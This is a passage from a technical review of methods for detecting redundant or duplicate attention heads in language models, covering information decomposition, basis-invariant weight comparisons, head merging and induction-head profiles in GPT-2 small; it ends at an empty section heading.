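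The logit lens may overstate the diversity of idle heads. Even a very short vector has a top token, so heads that write almost nothing can have different top tokens because of tiny variations that don't affect the model's prediction. Counting only heads with sizeable contributions would help.

Heads with different outputs aren't necessarily important either. In the same model, *HydraHead* tests how much each head matters for finding a fact in a long text. It replaces the head's output with its output on a prompt that contains a different fact, and measures how far the score moves from the original answer towards the other one. For 407 of the 448 heads, the replacement moved the score by less than 0.5% of the full difference. Only 29 heads reached the paper's 1% threshold for critical heads. Replacing most heads' outputs therefore had little effect on this task, even though the outputs differed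 between heads. These heads may matter for other tasks, or other heads may compensate for them.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Every measure so far compares two heads directly. Information decomposition measures what two sources reveal about a third quantity, the target, and whether they reveal the same thing. It starts from mutual information $I$, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The information that the sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about the target $Y$ consists of four parts:

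$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = Red + Unq_1 + Unq_2 + Syn$$

$$I(Y; X_1) = Red + Unq_1, \qquad I(Y; X_2) = Red + Unq_2$$

Redundant information is available from either source, and unique information from only one of them. Synergistic information is available only from both together.

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or. Two fair coins are tossed, and $Y$ is 1 if they land differently and 0 if they land the same. One coin alone gives no information about $Y$, so $Red$, $Unq_1$ and $Unq_2$ are all zero. Both coins together determine $Y$, which is one bit of information, and all of it is synergy. If instead both sources are copies of $Y$, the whole bit is redundant. Correlating each source with the target would detect the redundancy but not the synergy.

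In general, the three equations don't determine the four unknowns, so one also needs a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the two sources' individual information:

$$Red = \min\{I(Y; X_1),\, I(Y; X_2)\}$$

This rule can assign redundancy to sources that carry equal amounts of different information. Let $Y$ be the results of two independent coin tosses, and let each source be one of the tosses. Each source carries one bit about $Y$, so the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. But the tosses have nothing in common, so the natural answer is one unique bit from each. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the rule as canonical for Gaussian variables but only an upper bound on redundancy in general. They also note that researchers have proposed many alternatives, some of which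 rest on incompatible requirements.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used this framework to rank the heads of several language models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Their method has three steps.

1. Give the model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to abstract reasoning, and record the length of each head's output at each of 100 generated tokens.
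2. For each pair of heads, decompose the information that their lengths at one token carry about their lengths at the next. Keep the redundancy that remains redundant from one token to the next and the synergy that remains synergistic.
3. Average both scores over prompts and over all pairs that include a given head. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

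In all the models, heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic and heads in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. The result fits Bali and colleagues' finding that attention patterns are least alike in the middle layers, although the two measures have little else in common.

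The researchers used two interventions to test whether the ranking matters. First, they ablated heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model at each token of the intact model's response. The divergence grew faster than when they ablated heads in random order. Then they added random noise to the query and output weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on competition maths problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter reduced accuracy the most, and noise in the most redundant quarter the least.

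These results show that the ranking finds important heads, but synergy may not be the reason. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while a random selection comes from all layers, and middle-layer heads may matter more whatever their synergy. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations. The noise test also depends on the length of a head's averaged value vector, which multiplies the noise added to the head's output weights. If this vector is short, as in an idle head, little of the noise reaches the residual stream.

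Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that disturbing redundant heads has little effect because redundancy provides robustness. I doubt this is the whole explanation. If the redundant heads were copies of one another, disturbing one should be harmless, but disturbing a large group of them at once should damage all the copies. The small effect suggests that many of these heads aren't needed for maths problems, or that heads outside the group also provide what they write.

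### What the length of an output leaves out

The scores depend only on the lengths of the heads' outputs, which the researchers call a simplification. CKA ignores a rotation of a head's output if the rotation is the same for every token, but lengths stay the same even if the rotation differs from token to token, so the scores ignore direction entirely. For example, a head that writes (3, 4), then (5, 0), then (0, −5) would appear to carry no information because the length is always 5, even though the output changes each time.

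Two heads with unrelated outputs can also have output lengths that rise and fall together. For example, if one head copies names and another tracks quotation marks, but both write little at punctuation and more elsewhere, comparing their lengths would make them look redundant. The same would happen if all heads' outputs became shorter as the response grew and attention spread over more tokens.

The lengths aren't determined by what the head contributes, because the researchers measured them before applying the output weights. Suppose a head's averaged values alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the length is always 1. If we double the first coordinate and halve the output weights that multiply it, the head still contributes the same vectors, but its length now alternates between 2 and 1. The decomposition would then give a nonzero amount of information instead of zero. Using the length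 of the contribution itself would fix this problem, but it would still discard direction.

The scores also depend on the choice of target. The decomposition measures how well two lengths predict the same two lengths one token later, so a synergistic pair doesn't necessarily combine information about the text or the answer. Riedl and Rosas point out that the scores cover only synergy between two heads. If three coins are tossed and the target is whether the number of tails is odd, any two coins give no information about it, so a pairwise analysis would find no synergy even though all three coins together determine the target. A complete decomposition isn't practical because the number of parts grows too fast to compute with six or more sources.

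One could record how much each head's contribution raises the score of the next token in the response. This keeps more information about the output than its length alone, without decomposing whole vectors. The heads that copy names and the heads that track quotation marks would then look different whenever they favour different tokens, even if their outputs always had the same length.

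## Comparing the weights of heads

Comparing the weights of heads seems the most direct way to find duplicates, because a head's weights determine what it does on every possible text, while its attention patterns and outputs depend on the input text. However, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same head, so a comparison has to ignore differences in the weights that don't affect what the head does.

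### One head, many sets of weights

Consider a head with a head dimension of 1 in a two-dimensional residual stream, with $W_V = (2, 0)^\top$ and $W_O = (3, 1)$. A second head has $W_V = (-4, 0)^\top$ and $W_O = (-1.5, -0.5)$. The cosine between the two value matrices is −1, and so is the cosine between the two output matrices. But both heads have the same output-value matrix,

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

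so with equal attention patterns they write exactly the same vectors.

This is the change of basis from the first section, with $M = -2$. On the query-key side, the equivalent change replaces $W_Q$ with $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (M^{-1})^\top$. In GPT-2 small, each $M$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and each head has one $M$ for its queries and keys and another for its values and outputs. A head's 196,608 weights therefore include 8,192 degrees of freedom that don't affect its function. *FPTQuant* (2025) uses this freedom to store models at lower numerical precision, by multiplying the value weights by a suitable matrix and the output weights by its inverse.

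Rotary position encoding removes most of the freedom on the query-key side. It splits the head dimension into $d_h/2$ planes and rotates plane $p$ by the angle $n\varphi_p$ when query and key are $n$ tokens apart. Let $q_p$ and $q'_p$ be the two columns of $W_Q$ that belong to plane $p$, and $k_p$ and $k'_p$ those of $W_K$. The matrix that scores tokens at distance $n$ is then

$$W_Q R_n W_K^\top = \sum_{p=1}^{d_h/2} \Big[\cos(n\varphi_p)\,\big(q_p k_p^\top + q'_p k_p'^\top\big) + \sin(n\varphi_p)\,\big(q'_p k_p^\top - q_p k_p'^\top\big)\Big]$$

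The planes rotate at different speeds, so this matrix is the same for two heads at every distance only if both matrices in round brackets agree in every plane. Agreement between the ordinary QK matrices is a much weaker condition, because the ordinary QK matrix is the sum at $n = 0$, which contains only the first of the two. The changes of basis that Tran and colleagues allow for rotary models have two free numbers per plane, an angle and a scale, so a 64-dimensional head has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The output-value side keeps all 4,096 because the rotation doesn't affect it.

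*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as all but ubiquitous in open models. Heads in a group share their key and value weights, so they must also share any change of basis. This makes equality easy to test, because if $W_K$ has full rank, two heads in a group have the same QK matrix exactly when they have the same $W_Q$. If their query matrices differ, the distance between those matrices still depends on the basis.

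Some models, including BERT, also add a constant vector, called a bias, to every query and key. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, expanded the attention scores and showed that the key bias has no effect because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output. The query bias $b_Q$ adds $b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$ to the score of token $j$ regardless of which token is attending, so two heads with equal QK matrices can still have different patterns if this term differs.

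### When two layers compute the same function

The equivalence theorem of Tran and colleagues, summarised in the first section, rests on a result about linear independence. If the heads in a layer all have different, nonzero QK matrices, and their contributions add up to zero on every possible input, then every OV matrix in the layer is zero. With rotary encoding, the condition on the QK matrices becomes that the matrices $W_Q R_n W_K^\top$ are nonzero and that those of any two heads differ at some distance. The proof clears the denominators of the softmax, which leaves a sum of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, and then shows that this sum can vanish everywhere only if the OV matrices are zero.

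Subtracting one layer from another gives a single layer that contains the heads of both. If the two layers compute the same function, this difference is always zero, even though none of the OV matrices is zero. Each head in one layer must therefore have the same QK matrix as a head in the other, and their OV matrices must be equal so that they cancel. It follows that the layers differ only in the order of their heads and in changes of basis, which is the rest of the theorem.

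The independence result also implies that if a head has a nonzero OV matrix and its QK matrix differs from every other in the layer, deleting it changes the layer's function, and no adjustment of the other heads' OV matrices can restore that function on every input. Heads can be exact duplicates only if their QK matrices are equal, which is almost never true of trained heads.

The theorem concerns only exact equality on every possible input, including sequences of vectors that no text would ever produce. Two heads with slightly different QK matrices could agree to three decimal places on all real text, and the theorem gives no bound for that case. Finding near-duplicates requires measuring distances between weights.

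### Two heads with one pattern

The theorem leaves out heads with equal QK matrices, and these are the most interesting case for duplication. As the first section described, one can merge two such heads exactly, because they have the same pattern $A$ (without rotary encoding or biases). Written out with their value and output weights, their contributions sum to

$$C_1 + C_2 = A X W_V^1 W_O^1 + A X W_V^2 W_O^2 = A X \begin{bmatrix} W_V^1 & W_V^2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \end{bmatrix}$$

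The right-hand side is a single head with head dimension $2d_h$. Its OV matrix, $W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2$, can have up to twice the rank of an ordinary head's OV matrix, so a second head with the same attention pattern can still add capacity.

The rank of the sum depends on the directions that the heads read from and write to. It can't exceed the rank of either of the two stacked matrices. If both heads read values from the same $d_h$ directions, or both write to the same $d_h$ directions, the sum has rank at most $d_h$ and one ordinary head can replace the pair.

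Heads A and B from the first section are an example. Both read the first coordinate, but A writes to the first coordinate and the original B to the second. If their QK matrices are equal, the sum of their OV matrices is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This sum has rank 1, so a single head that reads the first coordinate and writes it to both coordinates can replace the pair exactly, even though A and B write in orthogonal directions. If B instead read the second coordinate and wrote to the second, the sum would be the identity matrix, which has rank 2, so no head with a head dimension of 1 could replace the pair.

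Between these extremes, one can measure how much a merger would lose. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of the summed OV matrix. The best approximation of rank $d_h$ keeps the largest $d_h$ of them and loses the share

$$L = \frac{\sum_{i > d_h} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

$L$ ranges from 0, when one ordinary head is enough, to 1/2, for the identity matrix. It weights all input directions equally, so it can overstate the loss if the heads differ mainly in directions that are rare in real text.

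Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, use the same kind of truncation to merge heads from separately fine-tuned copies of a model. They merge whole QK and OV matrices, then truncate each merged matrix to a chosen rank. A rank moderately above the head dimension improved performance, which suggests that the heads they merged relied on partly different directions.

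### Measuring the overlap between heads

Two scores measure how much the directions of two heads overlap. The older one is the Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues, which measures how strongly a head's output feeds into a head in a later layer. For an earlier head $h$ and a matrix $B$ of the later head,

$$CS = \frac{\|W_{OV}^h\, B\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^h\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

Here $B$ is the later head's $W_{QK}$ for the effect on its queries, $W_{QK}^\top$ for its keys and $W_{OV}$ for its values. The score lies between 0 and 1.

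Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that a few strong directions dominate this score, and propose the Projection Kernel instead. Each weight matrix of a head picks out a $d_h$-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The columns of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ span the subspaces that the head reads from, and the rows of $W_O$ span the one it writes to. To compare two subspaces, one finds the unit vector in each that makes the smallest angle $\theta_1$ with the other, then the next pair at right angles to the first, and so on. These are the principal angles. The Projection Kernel is

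$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{d_h} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2$$

where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and $d_h$ for identical ones.

The paper's toy example builds both subspaces from one set of perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, b_2, \dots$ If one subspace is spanned by $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ and the other by $b_2$, $b_3$ and $b_4$, two principal angles are 0° and one is 90°, so the kernel is 2, the number of shared dimensions.

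A change of basis within a head affects neither score. The Composition Score uses only the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, and the columns of $W_Q M$ span the same subspace as those of $W_Q$. (Cordonnier and colleagues write that two heads whose query and key matrices differ only by a rotation can have orthogonal column spaces. That is a slip, since a rotation can change every column but not the space they span.)

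The Composition Score and the Projection Kernel can disagree strongly. Suppose an earlier head writes to two directions, one with strength 10 and one with strength 1, and a later head reads from two directions with the same strengths. The Composition Score is 100/101, or 0.99, if the heads share only their strongest direction, and 1/101, or 0.01, if they share only their weakest. The Projection Kernel is 1 in both cases. Neither score is clearly better. The strong direction probably carries more of the signal, but the signal's actual strength also depends on the residual stream, which neither score includes.

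Two random subspaces also overlap somewhat. If $P$ and $P'$ are the matrices that project onto them, the kernel equals the trace of $PP'$. Averaged over random subspaces, $P'$ is $d_h/d$ times the identity matrix, so the expected kernel is $d_h^2/d$. For GPT-2 small, this is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3 out of a possible 64. The paper's approximation gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. A kernel of 7 is therefore far above chance, even though the subspaces share little more than a tenth of their dimensions.

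### Communication and duplication

The meaning of an overlap between two heads' weights depends on which weights are compared. Overlap between their query subspaces, or between their output subspaces, is relevant to duplication because it means that the heads read from or write to the same part of the residual stream. Overlap between an earlier head's output subspace and a later head's query subspace instead indicates communication, since the later head can read what the earlier one writes. Heads that communicate this way usually do different jobs.

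Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison. For communication, they scored all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small. The rank correlations between the two scores were 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% by either score. The team then checked whether highly ranked pairs contained the 36 heads with a known role in the name-completion task from the first section. For duplication, they compared weights of the same type and checked whether pairs of heads with the same role ranked above other pairs.

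| Measure | Known heads, output to query | Known heads, output to key | Known heads, output to value | Same role, precision-recall | Same role, ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.047 | 0.809 |
| Composition Score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.013 | 0.785 |
| CKA between weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.021 | 0.715 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.038 | 0.787 |

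All columns except the last give the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of correct items, which is 0.25 for the known heads. The Composition Score is therefore close to chance for queries and values. The highest kernels between outputs and keys included links from heads that attend to the previous token to induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Researchers already knew that induction heads depend on these previous-token heads, and heads linked in this way aren't duplicates.

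The last two columns average over query-query, key-key, value-value and output-output comparisons. The ROC value of 0.809 means that a pair of heads with the same role ranks above a pair with different roles about 81% of the time. But pairs with the same role are so rare that most highly ranked pairs don't share a role. For instance, only 15 of the 10,296 pairs consist of two induction heads. Some of the other highly ranked pairs may be real duplicates, since the labels come mostly from one task. Still, these results don't justify calling two heads duplicates based on a high kernel value.

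In two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the kernel again had the best precision-recall values for pairs with the same role, 0.027 and 0.032. In Qwen2, the Composition Score did slightly better than the kernel by the ROC measure. Qwen2 uses grouped-query attention, in which heads in a group share keys and values, so their key-key and value-value kernels are exactly 64 regardless of how the heads use them.

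Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared the distribution of kernels in GPT-2 small with the distribution for random subspaces. Query-query comparisons differed from it the most, so the subspaces from which heads read their queries overlap much more than chance would produce. This overlap may reflect the residual stream more than any duplication. If most of the stream's variation lies in a limited number of directions, heads with different functions would also have to read from those directions.

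Full overlap between subspaces is necessary for two heads to be duplicates, but it isn't sufficient. If one head's QK matrix is the negative of another's, all their query and key directions coincide, yet each head gives its highest scores to the tokens that the other scores lowest. To detect this, one has to compare the products themselves, for example by their cosine:

$$\cos(W_{QK}^1, W_{QK}^2) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big[(W_Q^{1\top} W_Q^2)(W_K^{2\top} W_K^1)\big]}{\|W_{QK}^1\|_F\,\|W_{QK}^2\|_F}$$

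This is −1 for the two opposite heads. The numerator is quick to compute because it needs only $d_h \times d_h$ matrices, and the same formula works for OV matrices. Tran and colleagues use a similar measure to match heads between models. They subtract each row's mean from the two heads' QK matrices, then add the squared distance between the results to the squared distance between the heads' OV matrices.

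### Shared query and key directions

Cordonnier and colleagues found a similar overlap in BERT. The QK matrix of a single head used most of its 64 dimensions. They then concatenated the query matrices of all 12 heads in a layer, did the same with the key matrices, and multiplied the two. A third of the 768 dimensions captured nearly all of the product, and they concluded that the heads use common subspaces.

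That product is the sum of the 12 QK matrices, so it is weak evidence for sharing. Two heads with opposite QK matrices would cancel and contribute no dimensions. A few heads with large weights could also dominate the sum, making it look low-dimensional even if no two heads shared a direction.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They replaced the separate query and key matrices of a layer with two shared matrices $\tilde{W}_Q$ and $\tilde{W}_K$, and gave each head $i$ a vector $m_i$ that says how much it uses each shared dimension:

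$$W_{QK}^i \approx \tilde{W}_Q\,\mathrm{diag}(m_i)\,\tilde{W}_K^\top$$

A tensor decomposition computes these matrices from a trained model and leaves the value and output matrices unchanged. In DeiT-B, an image classifier, ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.7% to 81.6% with 512 shared dimensions instead of 768, and to 80.7% with 256, all without retraining.

They fine-tuned BERT on each of eight language-understanding tasks, compressed it and then fine-tuned it again. The average score was 83.0 before compression, 82.5 with 384 dimensions, 81.7 with 256 and 77.6 with 128. On three of the tasks, they also tested BERT without the second round of fine-tuning. Performance held up down to 512 dimensions and then began to fall, but the second round recovered most of the loss down to 256.

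Some of this saving may come from spare dimensions within each head rather than from sharing. When the researchers trained a shallow image model from scratch, halving the query and key dimensions of separate heads left accuracy at 68.1%. Sharing helped only at a quarter of the original size, where shared heads reached 68.0% and separate heads reached 67.5%. The gain was clearer in a translation model. With a quarter of the original dimensions, shared heads matched the full model's score of 27.40 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, while separate heads scored 26.89.

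Even heads with a large overlap of this kind aren't necessarily interchangeable. Their vectors $m_i$ can differ completely, and two heads with opposite vectors have opposite scores, like the earlier pair. The experiments show that heads can produce different attention patterns using a shared set of directions.

### Averaging heads as a test

If two heads are the same, merging them should do no harm. The simplest way to merge them is to average their weights, but even this fails for identical heads when their bases differ. Maurya and colleagues give an example in which one head has the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and the other has $cW_Q$ and $W_K/c$. Both have the same QK matrix, but multiplying the averaged matrices gives

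$$\frac{(1 + c)(1 + 1/c)}{4}\, W_{QK}$$

For $c = 3$, the scores of the merged head are a third too large. Rotations make the scores too small. If the bases differ by a rotation of 90° in every plane, the scores are half their correct values, and at 180° the averaged matrices are zero. A failed merger is therefore evidence that the heads had different functions only if one has aligned their bases first.

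Tran and colleagues measured how much alignment matters between training runs. In six-layer models with four heads per layer, they retrained only the first attention layer, starting from several random initializations. Along a straight line between two of the resulting sets of weights, the loss rose above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. Putting the heads in matching order still left 62% to 91% of this rise, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also rotating each head's basis to match its partner's left only 10% to 16%, and more general changes of basis lowered it a little further. Much of the apparent difference between the trained layers was therefore a difference in coordinates.

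The best-known mergers within one model are conversions to grouped-query attention. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) divided the heads of T5 XXL, a text-to-text model, into groups and averaged the key matrices and the value matrices within each group. Every head kept its own query and output weights. They converted only the part of the model that generates text, then trained the model for a further 5% of the original amount of training. The average score over summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks was 47.2 for the original model, 47.1 with eight groups and 46.6 with a single group. Before the extra training, the version with eight groups already performed reasonably, but the version with one group was not yet useful.

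They didn't align the heads, so it is surprising that averaging worked better than keeping one head's keys and values for the whole group. A possible reason is that the score of head $a$ with the averaged key of $D$ heads is

$$q^a \cdot \bar{k} = \frac{1}{D}\, q^a \cdot k^a + \frac{1}{D} \sum_{b \ne a} q^a \cdot k^b$$

Averaging the heads' keys weakens each head's original score and adds a sum of products with the other heads' keys, which may be little more than noise. Keeping only one head's keys preserves that head's scores but discards those of all the others. Further training can strengthen a weak signal more easily than it can recreate a missing one.

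Jin, Song and colleagues (2024) added the alignment step in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*. In LLaMA2-7B, the keys of different heads in a layer were almost orthogonal, and so were the values. Because each head's coordinates are arbitrary, this would happen even if the heads computed the same thing. For every pair of heads, they recorded keys and values on 262,144 tokens and calculated the rotations that made one head's keys and values most similar to the other's. They could rotate values freely, but keys only within the planes used by rotary encoding. They folded each key rotation into both the key and query weights, and each value rotation into the value weights with its inverse in the output weights, so the model's function didn't change. The cosine similarities were much higher after alignment.

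Part of that increase may come from constant vectors, which can inflate a cosine (see the previous section). A free rotation makes this worse because it can always line up the two heads' average value vectors. If each head's value vectors have unit length and their average has length 0.6, alignment raises the mean cosine between the heads to at least 0.36, even when the parts that vary with the text are unrelated.

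Jin and colleagues then merged the 32 key-value heads in each layer into 16, 8 or 4 and retrained the model on eight question-answering datasets, with the unmerged model as a teacher. The teacher's average accuracy was 85.48%.

| Key-value heads left | Not aligned | Neighbouring heads, aligned | Heads with similar values, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.60% | 86.16% | 86.35% |
| 8 | 81.65% | 84.54% | 84.42% |
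| 4 | 77.03% | 81.77% | 82.36% |

(The aligned results use the version that minimises the distance between keys or values. The merged models also trained for more epochs than the teacher, which may explain why some of them scored higher.)

Alignment helps, and it helps more when more heads share the same keys and values. However, merging similar heads instead of neighbouring ones changed accuracy by less than 0.6 points in either direction. If a layer contained a few sets of near-duplicates among otherwise distinct heads, merging the duplicates should have given much higher accuracy than merging heads by position. Either the heads don't form such sets, or retraining made up for most of the difference. Accuracy after merging but before retraining, which the paper doesn't report, would help to distinguish these explanations.

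These mergers also leave each head considerable independence. Heads that share keys can have different queries and therefore different attention patterns, and heads that share values can write them in different directions. *More Value per Key* (2026) merges the keys of matched pairs of heads but keeps their values separate, so the heads share even less. A stricter test of duplication would merge the complete QK and OV matrices of two heads, reduce the merged matrices to the original rank, and measure the damage to the model before any retraining.

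## Comparing the functions heads have learned

Heads with different weights can still perform the same function on real text, and that function can't be determined from the distance between their weights. Researchers therefore also run every head through the same tests and compare the resulting functional profiles. Heads with equal profiles may still differ in ways the tests don't measure, so the choice of tests matters a lot.

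### Scores on synthetic inputs

The best-established test is the one for induction heads, which continue a text of the form A B ... A with B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Copying means the head's output raises the model's score for the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on memorised word pairs.

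If the random sequence has $T$ tokens and appears twice, the token at position $i$ in the second half first occurred at position $i - T$, and its successor stands at $i - T + 1$. The prefix-matching score is the average attention to that successor:

$$PM = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} A_{i,\,i-T+1}$$

Many studies compute only the prefix-matching score and skip the test for copying, although a head can attend to the right token without copying it. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that strong prefix matchers on random sequences behave similarly on well-formed input, which supports using the score alone. But *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples that produce induction heads, got worse results with prefix matching alone than with a test of the whole head.

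A profile usually combines several scores. With $s_{hk}$ for the score of head $h$ on test $k$, one subtracts the test's mean $m_k$ over all heads, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and measures the distance between heads:

$$d(h, h') = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{s_{hk} - s_{h'k}}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

The means cancel in the difference. Without the division, a score that ranges over tens of units would outweigh an attention score between 0 and 1.

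The distances still don't determine how many clusters to use. *Induction Meets Biology* found that three clusters gave the best silhouette score for the protein model ESM-3, but the score behaved differently for a second model, ESM-C. The researchers used three clusters for both because two clusters tended to merge heads that attend to fixed positions with heads that favour particular amino acids.

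The measured overlap between two sets of heads also depends on the cutoff used to select them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about the task that a prompt demonstrates. It selects the top 2% of heads by each score in 12 models. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, so a cutoff at the top 10% would have put many of the same heads in both sets.

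### Features attributed to a head

Synthetic tests only find functions that someone thought to test for. Others can be suggested by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few for each vector.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small. Its input is the vector $z$ that joins the averaged values of all 12 heads end to end, before the output weights. The autoencoder computes an activation $f_i$ for each feature and approximates $z$ by a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$:

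$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot z + a_i), \qquad z \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Typically 20 or fewer features were active at once. In a sample of 30 features per layer, people could interpret about 80%. One feature in layer 9, for example, predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half", and others in the same layer predict the next item in a series of numbers or dates.

Each direction $d_i$ consists of 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of its slice relative to the total:

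$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

This attribution uses only the autoencoder's weights. A second attribution also depends on the text. It splits $w_i \cdot z$ into the sum $\sum_j w_{i,j} \cdot z_j$, where $z_j$ is the part of $z$ from head $j$, so each head's term is its contribution to the feature's activation.

To check the first attribution, Kissane and colleagues selected the 586 features with a share of at least 0.6 for the main induction head of a two-layer model. Of these, 450 were usually active where induction would predict a particular token, compared with three of 500 features with a share below 0.1.

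A head's profile is then the list of features with the largest shares. This ranking favors features that one head produces nearly alone, which makes it poorly suited to finding duplicates. If two heads in a layer were exact copies, with the same basis, their slices would be equally long and neither could have more than half of any feature. Kissane and colleagues chose features this way to learn what is particular to each head, and they note that the method misses what several heads do together.

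The shares also depend on the arbitrary basis of each head's values. If a feature's slices have lengths 3 and 1 in two heads and 0 in the rest, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Tripling the second head's values and dividing its output weights by three makes the shares equal without changing the head's output. Multiplying each slice by its head's output weights before taking the length would avoid this.

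*Head Pursuit* (2025) approximates a head's outputs on many examples with a few directions from the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, so it needs no autoencoder. The head's profile is then a short list of tokens. These lists are easy to compare, even between layers, but they can describe a head's output only in terms of the vocabulary.

### Two induction heads in GPT-2 small

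Language models often have more induction heads than seem necessary. Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two, heads 5.1 and 5.5 (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). Kissane and colleagues compared the ten features with the largest shares for each head. The features of 5.1 were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, as in A B C ... A B, where C should come next. This suggested that 5.1 needs a long repeated prefix, while 5.5 needs only a single repeated token.

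They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. They generated random sequences in which the repeated prefix had a chosen length, and measured each head's attention to the token that should come next. With a prefix of one token, head 5.1 scored below 0.3, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7. With two or more tokens, the score of head 5.1 rose to over 0.7, and that of head 5.5 rose much less.

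Next, they took real long-prefix examples from the training data and shortened the match to one token by replacing the first A in A B C ... A B with a random token. Head 5.1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

Two further checks gave consistent results. The direct effect of head 5.1 on the score of the correct next token increased sharply with prefix length, while that of 5.5 stayed roughly constant. In a random sample of training text, 5.1 was mostly following a long prefix, and 5.5 a short one, when the head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to a token other than the start token.

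The standard test for induction heads would hardly have revealed this difference. When a sequence of 50 random tokens repeats, only the first token of the second half has a one-token match. At the other 49 positions, at least two tokens in a row match, and both heads attend to the same place. Their prefix-matching scores can therefore be close even though one of them largely ignores one-token matches.

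The similarity between the two heads is also asymmetric, which a symmetric score can't show. Head 5.5 attends to the expected token in most situations where 5.1 does, but the reverse isn't true. On text whose only repetitions are long, 5.5 might replace 5.1 quite well. On ordinary text, replacing 5.1 with a second copy of 5.5 would add weight to predictions from single-token matches, which are less reliable. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a newspaper article that mentions "Newport Folk". When "Newport" appears again, a model predicts "Folk", but the article continues with "Jazz".

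#### An earlier result on long prefixes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found long-prefix induction in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks, whose two induction heads are 1.5 and 1.6. They tested explanations by path patching, which feeds the original text through the routes in the network that are important according to the explanation, and a different text through all other routes. They scored each explanation from 0%, where the loss is as bad as when the two heads receive only unrelated input, to 100%, where the loss on every token matches the original.

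The textbook explanation, in which the head matches the current token against the token before each earlier position, scored only 28.2%. Allowing first-layer heads to pass on information about the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%, and letting the match include the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

Kissane and colleagues interpret this as long-prefix induction in both heads, in contrast to the division of labour in GPT-2 small. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the extra tokens to 1.5 and 1.6 together, so one head could account for most of the 6.6-point gain. Only testing each head separately would show whether the two models differ.

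Better evidence supports another difference between heads 1.5 and 1.6. Head 1.5 also seems to do what the researchers call parroting, which means attending to earlier tokens that tend to recur in any text, whether or not the preceding tokens match. Adding the routes that parroting needs brought the score to 73.5%. So even in a model with only two induction heads, the label "induction head" doesn't describe everything that 1.5 does.

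#### Why there are so many

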